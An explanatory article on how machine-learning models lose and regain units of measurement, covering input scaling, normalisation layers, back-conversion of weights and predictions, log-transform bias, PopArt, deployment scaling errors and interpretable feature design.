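# Keeping the variables of learned models readable: scaling, units and interpretability

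## Why the numbers inside a learned model lose their units

A learned model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. To predict house prices, for instance, someone collects records of past sales, chooses a general form for the function, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the function until its predictions are close to the recorded prices. Linear regression, which multiplies each number describing a house by a weight and adds up the results, is the simplest such model in common use. A neural network repeats much the same calculation many times, in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers.

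The inputs to such a model are facts about a house, such as four rooms and 1,500 metres to the station, and the output is a price in euros. Parameters are the weights that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every house. Activations are intermediate results that the model calculates separately for each house. The term *internal variable* covers both parameters and activations, meaning any number that stands between the input and the output.

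A model's inputs and outputs usually have units because people measured them, but its internal variables usually have none that anybody could state. Model builders cause some of this loss on purpose when they rescale the data to speed up training. The rest comes from the arithmetic of neural networks, whether or not anyone intends it.

### What makes a number legible

The number 1,500 means little by itself. A reader needs its unit, the reference amount being counted (here, metres), and its zero point, since "1,500 metres from the station" and "1,500 metres further than the average house" describe different houses. A plausible range also helps, because a reader who knows that the town is 12 kilometres across will recognise 90,000 as a mistake. Finally, the variable needs an accurate name. If it is called "distance to the station", moving the house a kilometre further from the station should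 raise it by 1,000, and repainting the front door should not change it.

A *legible variable* is one whose unit, zero point and plausible range the intended reader knows, and whose values behave as its name implies. A pressure in hectopascals is therefore legible to a meteorologist but not to most house buyers. Documentation can supply the unit, zero point and range, but someone has to test against data whether the values behave as the name implies.

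By this definition, a number can have a unit and still be illegible. Suppose a modeller standardises distance, replacing metres with standard deviations from the mean. A value of −0.4 then has an exact unit (one standard deviation of the training data) and an exact zero (the mean of that data), but few readers know either one.

### Why training favours variables of similar size

Most training procedures are versions of gradient descent, which computes the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. In the plain version, a single number, the learning rate, scales the steps for all parameters, which causes problems when the parameters have different units.

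For example, a linear model might predict price from the number of rooms, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the distance to the station in metres, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The example assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the modeller has centred the inputs and the price by subtracting their means. The prediction is *w*₁ × rooms + *w*₂ × distance, and the error is half the average squared gap between prediction and price. Plotted against the two weights, this error forms a bowl. Its curvature in the direction of each weight equals the variance of the matching input, which is 1.2² = 1.44 for rooms and 1,500² = 2,250,000 for distance. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, called the *condition number*, is (1,500/1.2)², or about 1.56 million, so the bowl is long and extremely narrow.

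Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, worked out how this ratio affects the learning time of a single linear unit. Let η be the learning rate and λ the curvature in some direction. After *k* steps, the gap to the minimum in that direction is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ times the initial gap. It shrinks to zero only if η is smaller than 2/λ, so the direction with the largest curvature limits the learning rate for every direction. With η set to one over the largest curvature, the weight on distance reaches its minimum in one step, while the weight on rooms approaches its own on a time scale equal to the condition number. The table shows how many steps the rooms weight then takes to close 99 per cent of its initial gap.

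| Unit of distance | Standard deviation of distance | Condition number | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres | 1,500 | about 1.56 million | about 7.2 million |
| kilometres | 1.5 | about 1.56 | 5 |
| standard deviations (rooms likewise) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row describes the same houses. Switching from metres to kilometres gives most of the benefit and makes the model no harder to read, since kilometres are at least as familiar for this purpose. Miles would do about as well, with a ratio of 1.66. A well-chosen everyday unit sometimes removes the conflict between ease of training and ease of reading entirely, so it is worth looking for one before using standard deviations.

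Changing the units does not always work, because it cannot remove correlation between inputs. If the number of rooms and the floor area have a correlation of 0.9, the condition number is 19 even after perfect standardisation. The inputs' zero points matter too. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla showed that when *N* independent inputs have the same nonzero mean *m* and the same variance *v*, one curvature is about *Nm*² + *v* while the others stay near *v*. These values are exact with unlimited data. With 100 inputs of mean 1 and variance 1, the ratio is 101. Subtracting the means fixes this and makes the variables only a little harder to read, because "half a room more than average" is still measured in rooms.

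There is also little point in trying to reach a ratio of exactly 1. In the same analysis, a limited training sample spreads the curvatures out even when the inputs are independent, centred and of equal variance. For a model with many inputs and four training examples per input, its formula gives a ratio of 9. Reducing the ratio from 1.56 to 1 is therefore hardly worth using a unit that no reader knows.

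Le Cun, Kanter and Solla also applied the argument to the network's later layers. Each unit in a later layer takes the activations of the layer below as its inputs, and these have means and variances of their own. This explained why networks built on the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie on both sides of zero, trained faster than networks built on the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. They suggested keeping a running estimate of each activation's mean and subtracting it. In *Efficient Backprop*, Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) collected practical tricks of this kind and explained why they work, and the chapter became a standard reference for preparing inputs.

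### The scale that training does not determine

A modeller who rescales an input knows the rule and can invert it to recover the original values. But nobody chooses the scale of a network's internal variables, so there is often no rule to invert.

Suppose a hidden unit contributes *v* × ReLU(*wx*) to the output, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *w* is 0.5, *v* is 3 and *x* is 4, the activation is 2 and the contribution is 6. Multiplying *w* by 10 and dividing *v* by 10 raises the activation to 20 but leaves the contribution at 0.3 × 20 = 6. The contribution stays the same for every *x*, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) whenever *c* is positive. If the unit also adds a constant (a bias) before the ReLU, the constant must be multiplied by 10 too. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) goes through the algebra line by line for a unit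 anywhere in a fully connected network.

This is *rescaling freedom*. Each hidden unit has its own positive factor, so a network with 1,000 hidden units has 1,000 factors that can be adjusted without changing the function it computes. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the resulting family of networks a scale orbit. This freedom makes the numbers inside a network much harder to interpret. Suppose the activation of 2 was a length in metres. In the rescaled network, the same length appears as 20, as if measured in decimetres, and no amount of input-output data could distinguish the two versions.

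Moving scale between the incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change what the network computes, but it does change how the network learns. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that it changes how fast each set of weights turns during training. In the example, the slope with respect to *w* is proportional to *v*, so after the tenfold exchange *w* is ten times larger and its updates are ten times smaller. Relative to its size, *w* moves a hundred times more slowly, and *v* a hundred times faster. Training may well turn the two versions into different functions, even though they start as the same one.

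Training gives *w* and *v* definite values, but these depend heavily on the starting values and the learning rate. A common penalty on large weights adds *w*² + *v*² to the error. For a fixed product *wv*, this penalty is smallest when *w* and *v* are equal in size, which sets a definite scale but one unrelated to metres. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses the freedom to choose a scale, and proposes a principled way to rescale ReLU networks. Its purpose is again to make training faster and more stable rather than to make the network easier to read.

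Ranking a network's hidden units by the variance of their activations is an unreliable way to find the important ones, because the variance depends on how each unit is scaled. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a work on removing units from networks, points out that multiplying a unit's activation by *s* multiplies its variance by *s*², so rescaling the units can produce any ranking among those that vary, without changing any predictions. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights removes this problem, because *s* cancels and the product measures the unit's effect downstream. This product is a sound measure of importance, but it does not give the activation a unit of measurement.

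### What a normalisation layer discards

The activations of later layers shift whenever the weights below them change, so normalizing the inputs once, before training, does not keep those activations normalized. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) named this internal covariate shift in *Batch Normalization* and set out to reduce it. They cited *Efficient Backprop* for the long-known observation that networks train faster on whitened inputs, which have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. Since each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer below, they reasoned that whitening the inputs of every layer should bring a similar benefit.

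Batch normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation of each activation over a small group of training examples (a mini-batch), then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The layer usually then applies a gain and a shift, both learned in training. If an activation is a distance in metres, a house at 2,000 metres gets the normalised value 2 in a mini-batch with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 500, but −0.5 in one with mean 3,000 and standard deviation 2,000. The normalised value measures the house's distance relative to the others in its mini-batch rather than in metres.

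The loss of units caused by batch normalization can be reversed once training ends. *Batch Normalization Preconditioning for Neural Network Training* (2021) notes that the network in use, which may receive a single input, differs from the network in training, which depends on the whole mini-batch. In use, standard implementations replace the mini-batch statistics with stored averages. The layer then scales its inputs by known constants, so the scaling can be inverted.

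Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in 2016, and RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in 2019, make the original scale harder to recover. Both are common in language models. They compute their statistics across the activations of a single example, both during and after training. RMSNorm divides a list of activations by their root mean square, the square root of the average of their squares. The pair (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and so does the pair (300, 400). The output keeps the ratio of the two numbers but loses their overall size, which later layers cannot recover unless another path in the network carries it. The gain applied afterwards does not restore the size, because it is the same for every example.

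Statistics taken across different variables also mix their units. If a house has 4 rooms, is 1,500 metres from the station and has 90 square metres of floor space, subtracting the mean of these three numbers and dividing by their standard deviation gives (−0.77, 1.41, −0.64). With the distance in kilometres, the result is (−0.68, −0.74, 1.41). This change of unit alone moves distance from the largest of the three values to the smallest. *Towards fully covariant machine learning* (2023) argues that it makes no sense to compute one scale from features with different units, and that naive normalisation breaks symmetries that a model of the physical world ought to respect, such as invariance to the choice of units.

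The alternative in that work is to choose one scale *L* for length and one scale *T* for time so that the scaled variables have a spread of about one. Every length is divided by *L*, every acceleration by *L*/*T*² and every frequency by 1/*T*, which leaves pure numbers. This preserves the physical relations between the variables, and a reader has to remember only two constants instead of one for each variable. However, the scaling fits less closely, since two constants cannot give twenty variables exactly the same spread.

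### Neural units and human units

*Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary that covers all of these cases. It is modelled on dimensional analysis in physics, where one can add metres to metres but not to seconds, and where the argument of an exponential must be a pure number. The *neural unit* of an internal variable is the rule by which it changes when somebody rescales the network's computation. If multiplying one part of the network by *c* also multiplies an activation by *c*, the two share a unit; if the activation doesn't change, it is dimensionless.

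Each operation in a model has its own rule for units. Terms in a sum must have the same unit. A weight converts the unit of its input into the unit of its output, so a weight that turns metres into euros is in euros per metre. ReLU's output has the same unit as its input. The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent need dimensionless inputs, because their curves bend at fixed input values and a change of unit would move the same quantity to a different part of the curve. This is also why ReLU's exact rescaling freedom does not extend to them. Normalisation removes the unit. If *N* divides a vector by its root mean square, then *N*(*cx*) = *N*(*x*) for every positive *c*.

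The rules also help explain the house-price example. If the error is a pure number, a weight in euros per metre has a slope in metres per euro. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the slope from the weight, so the units match only if the learning rate has units of (euros per metre) squared. A single learning rate shared by all weights cannot have the right units for both a weight in euros per metre and one in euros per room. Changing metres into kilometres makes the weight a thousand times larger and its slope a thousand times smaller, so the size of a step relative to the weight falls by a factor of a million, the same factor as between the first two rows of the table.

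Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, divides each slope by a running estimate of its size. Kim and colleagues observe that the quotient has no units and must still be multiplied by a scale specific to the parameter. Without that factor, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the value it needs to reach is −20 euros per metre or 15,000 euros per room.

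For quantities that need units, Kim and colleagues prescribe a factorisation:

quantity with units = scale × dimensionless coordinate

A price of 330,000 euros might be written as a scale of 300,000 euros times a coordinate of 1.1. The network computes on the coordinate and uses the scale only when an output requires it. Discarding the scale provably loses nothing when the answer does not depend on it, but the network has to keep it when the answer depends on absolute size. The network must also keep any ratio between two quantities that share a unit. For example, the distance to the station divided by the distance to the nearest school is a pure number that may well help to predict the price, but a network that normalises the two distances separately loses it.

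A neural unit specifies how a variable would change under rescaling, which depends on the network's wiring. Kim and colleagues explicitly apply the term where no physical unit exists, as in a language model, whose activations have neural units although its input words have no physical units. A variable can therefore satisfy every rule without anyone knowing what it stands for. The factorisation also allows a human unit, because the model's builder can take the scale from something measured, such as the typical price in the training data. If training sets the scale instead, the formula still holds, but the reader has two unexplained numbers instead of one.

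## Scaling variables for training and converting them back

If the scale of a variable comes from measured data, anyone who has kept the scale can restore the unit. The builder chooses a scaling rule for each variable, stores its constants in the same file as the model, and trains on the scaled values. The builder then applies the inverse rule (*back-conversion*) to whatever people will read and checks the result on cases with known answers. For a linear model this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Logarithms and scales that change during training need more care, and some mistakes appear only when someone connects the finished model to new data.

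### From standard deviations back to euros

In the house-price example, rooms and distance keep their standard deviations of 1.2 rooms and 1,500 metres. Suppose that their means are 4 rooms and 2,000 metres, and that price has mean 300,000 euros and standard deviation 100,000. The builder standardises all three, and training arrives at a weight of 0.48 for rooms and −0.30 for distance. One standard deviation more in rooms thus goes with 0.48 standard deviations more in price. Written out, the trained model is

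(price − 300,000) / 100,000 = 0.48 × (rooms − 4) / 1.2 − 0.30 × (distance − 2,000) / 1,500

Multiplying both sides by 100,000 and collecting terms gives each weight its unit back. The weight on rooms becomes 0.48 × 100,000 / 1.2 = 40,000 euros per room, and the weight on distance becomes −0.30 × 100,000 / 1,500 = −20 euros per metre. In general, one multiplies a standardised weight by the standard deviation of the output and divides it by that of the input. The means all end up in the intercept, which is 300,000 − 40,000 × 4 + 20 × 2,000 = 180,000 euros:

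price = 180,000 + 40,000 × rooms − 20 × distance

The converted formula can first be checked on a house with four rooms, 1,500 metres from the station. Its scaled inputs are 0 and −0.33, so the scaled output is 0.1 and the price is 310,000 euros. The converted formula gives 180,000 + 160,000 − 30,000, which is also 310,000. But this house has exactly the average number of rooms, so the two results would match even if the coefficient for rooms were wrong, provided that the builder had computed the intercept from the same wrong coefficient. A test house should therefore differ from the average in every input, as does one with six rooms, 500 metres from the station, for which both formulas give 410,000 euros.

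The intercept is nominally the price of a house with no rooms at the station. Readers may prefer an equivalent form that starts with 300,000 euros for the average house, adds 40,000 for each room above four and subtracts 20 for each metre beyond 2,000 from the station. Multiplying an error by the standard deviation of the price, 100,000 euros, converts it to euros, so a typical error of 0.25 standard deviations is 25,000 euros. For a variance, the multiplier is the square of that standard deviation.

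Products of inputs are a trap. Suppose the builder adds a term for standardised rooms times standardised distance, with weight −0.09, and the other weights stay as they were. Converted and multiplied out, the model becomes

price = 140,000 + 50,000 × rooms + 0 × distance − 5 × rooms × distance

The coefficient of distance, now zero, is the effect of distance on a house with no rooms. For a house with four rooms, the effect is still −20 euros per metre. The centred form is better to print because a hurried reader might take the zero to mean that distance doesn't matter.

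The same rule applies to the first and last layers of a neural network. Dividing the first layer's weights by the input standard deviations, multiplying the last layer's by the output standard deviation and adjusting the biases gives a network that takes metres and returns euros. It computes the same function as before, and its hidden activations don't change, so the conversion doesn't make them easier to read. Training on raw metres would have produced a different network, because the choice of units affects training.

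### Models of change over time

Many models in engineering predict how fast a system changes. In the linear case, a list of variables **x** describes the state, and d**x**/dt = *A***x**, where the entry of *A* in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which variable *i* changes per unit of variable *j*. Leaving the means aside, let *S* be the diagonal matrix of the standard deviations, so that **x** = *S***z** for a scaled state **z**. If training finds d**z**/dt = *Ã***z**, then d**x**/dt = *SÃ***z** = *SÃS*⁻¹**x**, and therefore

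*A* = *SÃS*⁻¹

Converting a matrix back to the original units means multiplying each entry by the standard deviation of its row's variable and dividing it by that of its column's variable. If the matrix describes how outside inputs affect the state, the divisor is the standard deviation of the input.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Power System Modeling and Analysis Across Wide Operating Ranges*, applied this rule to a model of the power grid of Guangdong, China. They simulated 200 disturbances, stored the scales when they prepared the data, trained networks to produce the matrices for each operating condition, and then converted the matrices back. Because the data came from a simulator, they could compare the converted entries with the true ones. The rate at which a generator's angle changes with its speed was 314.18, against a true value of 314.16, which is 2π times a grid frequency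 of 50 hertz. The effect of angle on speed was −0.2961, against a true value of −0.2967. An engineer can recognise 314.18 on sight, but not in the scaled matrix, where the same entry would be 3.14 if the standard deviations were, say, 0.2 for the angle and 0.002 for the speed.

Liu and colleagues also compared eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether disturbances die out and how fast. The eigenvalues matched closely, but this does not test the conversion, because *Ã*, the correct conversion *SÃS*⁻¹ and the backwards conversion *S*⁻¹*ÃS* all have the same eigenvalues. Their diagonal entries are also the same. In the example, converting backwards would turn 3.14 into 0.0314 instead of 314 without changing the eigenvalues. Only entries that link variables with different scales can reveal this mistake.

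### Physical constants from a scaled equation

Sometimes the model contains a known physical law with unknown constants, and the aim is to recover the constants. Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa (2026), in *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals*, studied sensors whose polymer films absorb gas and swell. The concentration in the film, *F*, follows the concentration in the air, *G*:

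d*F*/dt = (*KG* − *F*) / τ

The time constant τ, in seconds, tells how slowly the film responds. The partition coefficient *K* tells how much gas the film holds at equilibrium for a given concentration in the air. After standardising both concentrations, the equation for the scaled values *f* and *g* is d*f*/dt = *ag* − *bf* + *c*. Substituting the scaling rules, with means *m* and standard deviations *s*, gives

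*a* = *K s*_G / (τ *s*_F),  *b* = 1/τ,  *c* = (*K m*_G − *m*_F) / (τ *s*_F)

The time constant is then 1/*b*, with no standard deviation involved, because *b* multiplies the same variable whose rate of change is on the left side of the equation. Dividing *a* by *b* gives *K* = (*a*/*b*) × (*s*_F/*s*_G), which requires both standard deviations. Nobody measured the concentration in the film, so *s*_F is unknown. The three equations contain four unknowns (*K*, τ, *m*_F and *s*_F). The sensor's signal doesn't provide the missing information, because training also sets the film's stiffness, and doubling the film concentration while halving the stiffness would leave the signal unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore report time constants but no partition coefficients. A separate measurement of the film would be enough to determine *K*.

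Their time constants also show that a number can have the right unit and still be unreliable. Over five training runs with different random starting values, one coating had a time constant for ethanol of 0.99 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.27. For polystyrene it was 4.21 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.96. The conversion from *b* to seconds is exact, so the spread comes from differences in *b* between runs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that several values may fit the data about equally well, or that the film drifted during the measurements.

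Runs can also agree on a value that the data barely determine. A ratio of two stiffnesses came out at 1.002 for every coating, with almost no spread, but training had allowed only values of at least 1. The gas entered the films too slowly for the two stiffnesses to have visibly different effects, so the data had little influence on the ratio, and it stayed near its lower limit.

### Logarithms, means and medians

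A few very expensive houses skew house prices, so modellers often train on the logarithm of price. This also helps readers, because a weight of 0.10 on rooms means that each extra room multiplies the price by e^0.10, an increase of about 10.5 per cent whatever the currency. Switching from euros to thousands of euros subtracts 6.91 from every log price, which changes only the intercept.

Predictions are harder to convert back. Suppose two houses look identical in the data, but one sells for 200,000 euros and the other for 450,000. A model trained on squared error in log price predicts the average of the two logarithms. Exponentiating that average gives 300,000 euros, but the average price is 325,000. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is below the average of the exponentials unless all the values are equal. This is an example of Jensen's inequality.

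The 300,000 is the median price if the errors in log price are symmetric. Half the houses then sell above the predicted log price and half below, and exponentiating preserves order. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the mean is the median times e^(*s*²/2). With *s* = 0.4 this factor is 1.083, so the mean is about 8 per cent higher than the median.

Whether to report the median or the mean depends on how the prediction will be used. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* points out that the median minimises the average absolute error and the mean minimises the average squared error. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) gives a more practical reason to prefer the mean, which is that means can be added up but medians can't. A buyer can use the median for one house, but a city that adds up 10,000 medians to estimate the total value of its housing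 will get a figure nearly 8 per cent too low in the example. Prediction intervals can be converted back without any correction, because each limit is a quantile and keeps its rank.

*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) traces a chronic shortfall in sales forecasts to converting predictions back to their original units. The models' errors averaged close to zero in log units, so checking errors only on that scale would miss the bias, which appeared when the forecasters exponentiated the outputs. It occurred with both neural networks and boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, and with square roots as well as logarithms.

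The size of the bias depends on how spread out the values are. In *TranSUN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on eight artificial distributions with known means. With a target of ln(*y* + 1), the converted predictions were 2 to 53 per cent too low. Training on *y*² and taking the square root made predictions 2 to 175 per cent too high.

One correction for logarithms, used by forecasting software such as tidyverts (a family of R packages), is to multiply the median by approximately 1 + *s*²/2. With *s* = 0.4 this gives 1.08, close to the normal formula's 1.083, but with *s* = 1 it gives 1.5 instead of 1.65. Another correction, the *smearing* method of Duan (1983), assumes no particular distribution. It exponentiates the model's log-scale errors on known cases, averages the exponentiated values, and multiplies every converted prediction by that average.

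However, *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) notes that the right factor may vary with the inputs, in which case a constant factor leaves a persistent error. Suppose half the houses are flats with a log standard deviation of 0.2 and half are villas with 0.6. The correct factors are about 1.02 and 1.20. The smearing factor for the whole set is 1.11, which makes predictions 9 per cent too high for flats and 7 per cent too low for villas. The remedy is to fit a second model that predicts the factor from the inputs.

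Yu and colleagues build that second model into the first. An extra branch of the network learns the ratio of the true value to the converted prediction, and the converted prediction is multiplied by this ratio to give the final one. This reduced the error on the artificial data to below 0.7 per cent. Learning the inverse ratio and dividing by it gives a different result. For the two houses above, it would give 277,000 euros, which is further from the mean than the uncorrected figure.

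Some users convert log predictions back without correcting the bias in the mean. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, worked with the office that values homes for taxation in Cook County, Illinois, where the model predicts log price. They exponentiate directly and state that this leaves the bias uncorrected. When they changed the training objective to make valuations of cheap and expensive homes more even, the share of variance in dollar prices that the model explained on held-out sales rose slightly, from 0.893 to 0.897, although the error in log price grew by 3.1 per cent. They attribute the rise to the overall level of the valuations. A model can therefore look more accurate in dollars because the overall level of its predictions has shifted, without predicting individual prices any better.

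### Scales that move during training

In the cases so far, the builder could compute every mean and standard deviation before training. This is often impossible in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A network predicts the total future reward, and the rewards may grow a thousandfold as the agent improves.

DQN, an early system for playing Atari video games, handled differences in reward size by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far fewer, but after clipping both counted as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) replaced clipping with a scale that adapts to the data. Its method keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network on targets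 standardised using these estimates.

Let the last layer compute *wh* + *b* from the activations *h* below it, so that the output in original units is σ(*wh* + *b*) + μ. Changing only μ and σ then changes the model's predictions. Suppose a run of expensive sales moves a house-price model's running mean from 300,000 to 350,000 euros and its standard deviation from 100,000 to 150,000. The predicted price of a house with a scaled output of 0.1 rises from 310,000 to 365,000 euros, though the model has learned nothing new about that house.

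The correction follows from requiring the output to stay the same for every *h*:

σ_new(*w*_new *h* + *b*_new) + μ_new = σ(*wh* + *b*) + μ

The terms with *h* must match, and so must the terms without it. Hence

*w*_new = (σ/σ_new) *w*  and  *b*_new = (σ*b* + μ − μ_new) / σ_new

For the example house, the new scaled output is (10,000 − 50,000) / 150,000 = −0.267, and −0.267 × 150,000 + 350,000 is again 310,000 euros. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the method PopArt, for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The weights now make sense only with the current μ and σ, so a builder has to save all three at the same moment.

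In one test, a small network learned to read binary numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 included once every thousand examples. Rescaling without the correction learned faster than plain gradient descent, but each outlier spoiled the predictions for ordinary numbers. The correction preserved the faster learning and prevented most of this damage. On 57 Atari games, PopArt without clipping did at least as well as clipping on 32, and the median difference in score was close to zero. Without clipping, the agent began to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Recovering the original unit of reward lowered its score in some other games, because the true rewards led it to pursue large short-term gains.

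Later users report mixed results with PopArt. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) found it significantly worse than its own method for Atari, possibly because the training data contained large rewards from the start, so early updates may have damaged the weights before the running estimates caught up. Implementations also limit σ to avoid numerical problems. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) keeps it between 0.0001 and 1,000,000, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) between 0.001 and 1,000. Converting back still works if the builder stores the limited σ, because that is the value the network used.

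A fixed transformation avoids running estimates. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use the symlog function, sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1). It leaves small numbers almost unchanged, compresses large ones and, unlike the logarithm, accepts zero and negative values. It turns 0.1 into 0.095, 1,600 into 7.38 and −1,600 into −7.38. The inverse, symexp, is sign(*y*) × (e^|*y*| − 1). They prefer symlog to running statistics because the targets then stay fixed during training. With symlog and other stabilising techniques, they trained one configuration on more than 150 tasks. *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026) applies symlog to a network's inputs and symexp to its outputs, so users see only original values.

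The result of symlog depends on the unit of *x*, because the 1 inside the logarithm stands for one of that unit. Distances of 300 and 3,000 metres become 5.7 and 8.0 when *x* is in metres, but 0.26 and 1.39 when it is in kilometres. A stored symlog rule is therefore incomplete without the unit.

The other drawback is the bias already described for logarithms, which can be large. If a reward is 0 or 1,600 with equal probability, its mean is 800, but converting the mean of the symlog values back gives 39. For targets that may be random, Hafner and colleagues instead have the network assign probabilities to a series of fixed reward values, spaced further apart at larger magnitudes. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of these values in original units. This avoids the bias because the averaging happens after the conversion. PopArt avoids it too, because it converts values by multiplying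 by one constant and adding another, so converting the mean gives the same result as averaging the converted values.

Some models compute a new scale for every example. In *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*, McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2023) trained one network on several kinds of simulated fluid. For each example, they saved the mean and standard deviation of every physical field and used them to scale the inputs and convert the outputs back. The conversion back is exact, but a scaled value of 0.5 stands for a different speed in each example. As with RMSNorm, the scaled values also no longer contain the overall size of the original values.

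### Errors after deployment

A model with correct back-conversion can still give wrong predictions if its input data is not in the form it was built for. Few of these errors stop the program. The table shows how the common ones affect the linear house-price model, which should predict a price of 310,000 euros for the four-room house at 1,500 metres.

| Error | Effect | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recomputes the means and standard deviations on the new houses | In a suburb with averages of 4 rooms and 5,000 metres, the average house costs 300,000 euros instead of 240,000 | Every batch has an average prediction of 300,000; a house changes price with the others in its batch |
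| Distances arrive in kilometres | The house costs 340,000 euros | The scaled distance is about −1.33 for every house, and distance has no visible effect |
| Two programs both scale the inputs | The house costs 180,000 euros | Predictions cluster around the intercept |
| Two programs both convert the output | The house costs 31 billion euros | Obvious at first sight |
| A program clips scaled distances at 3 | A four-room house at 9,000 metres costs 210,000 euros instead of 160,000 | After back-conversion, many houses lie at exactly 6,500 metres |

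Scaling a value and then converting it back detects only clipping. A distance of 1.5 comes back unchanged whether it is in metres or kilometres, and so does a value scaled with the wrong mean. Storing all the raw inputs and the expected prices of a few houses with the model, and running those houses through the whole system after every change, will catch recomputed statistics and double scaling. To catch a change of unit in the source data, the system has to check that values are plausible in the original unit. For example, if nearly all houses in the training data were more than 100 metres from the station, there is reason to stop when every house in a day's data is closer than 12 metres.

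Recomputing scaling statistics when the model is used is an error only if it was trained with fixed ones. McCabe and colleagues compute the statistics for each example in both training and use, so the network always receives inputs scaled the same way. Zhou and colleagues instead apply the training set's statistics to the test data.

Wrong inputs don't always produce visibly wrong outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested their finished gas-sensor model by shifting one of its twelve channels by up to one standard deviation, or by shrinking it to as little as a fifth of its size, which has much the same effect as changing its unit. The estimated gas concentrations changed only modestly. But the network also reconstructs each channel's signal, and the reconstruction differed more and more from the faulty input, which revealed which channel was faulty. The test covered one faulty channel at a time,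 so it doesn't show what would happen if a change of unit affected several at once.

Unlike the other errors, clipping cannot be reversed after it is found, because no inverse rule can recover an original value of 9,000 metres from a clipped value of 6,500. A builder who needs clipping for stable training can keep the raw value alongside the clipped one and mark every prediction that used a clipped input.

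## Choosing what readers see and translating explanations

A model's builder can convert scaled inputs back to their original units, but a model may have hundreds of inputs, and few readers need them all. The builder still has to decide which inputs, known as *features*, to show each reader and in what form. The same fact can be expressed as a *model-ready* feature, in the form the model computes with, or as an *interpretable* feature, in a form the reader understands.

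This choice mattered a great deal in *Sibyl* (2021), a study in which Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on each report. A model with 461 features gave the team a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. The model was a LASSO regression, a linear model whose training sets many weights to exactly zero. Textbooks often call such models inherently interpretable.

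The screeners had trouble with the features rather than the arithmetic. A child's age appeared both as a number and as true-or-false statements such as "child is less than 1 year old", so an explanation could show a large effect for one age group and almost none for age itself. Another line read "child has siblings: false". Zytek and colleagues merged the age columns into one line, changed the siblings line to "child does not have siblings", and showed ten factors by default instead of more than 400. They also replaced "positive" and "negative" with "risk" and "protective" factors, because a positive contribution raises the child's predicted risk.

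Asking readers what they want will not uncover every problem of this kind. Zytek (2025) reports in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* that some of the confusion did not appear in interviews, only later when the screeners worked through simulated cases.

### Ten properties of a feature

In *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues drew on this project and four others to propose a taxonomy of features. They had reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 defined the term, even briefly. Many of those definitions required only that a human had chosen the feature, so the features that confused the screeners would have qualified. The taxonomy lists separate properties, and different readers need different combinations of them.

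| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the quantity to predict | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | Numbers instead of category names, for a linear regression |
| Model-ready | It has the final form used in training | A standardised elevation |
| Readable | It uses words and codes the reader knows | "Mother is missing date of birth" instead of "M_miss_DOB" |
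| Human-worded | It uses the reader's natural phrasing | "Gender: male" instead of "gender is male: true" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity the reader can reason about | Age, but probably not log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the prediction | Past referrals, for risk to a child |
| Abstract concept | Experts have combined several measurements into one idea | "Participation", from videos watched and homework attempted |
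| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | A mean heart rate shown beside the recording |
| Simulatable | The reader could recompute it from the raw data | A test-grade trend with its formula stated |

Some properties of features imply others. A human-worded feature is always readable, a model-ready one is model-compatible, and a simulatable one is trackable, but the reverse doesn't hold for any of the three. For example, "test grade over time" is trackable because it clearly comes from test grades, but it isn't simulatable. It could be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average, so nobody could recompute it from the name.

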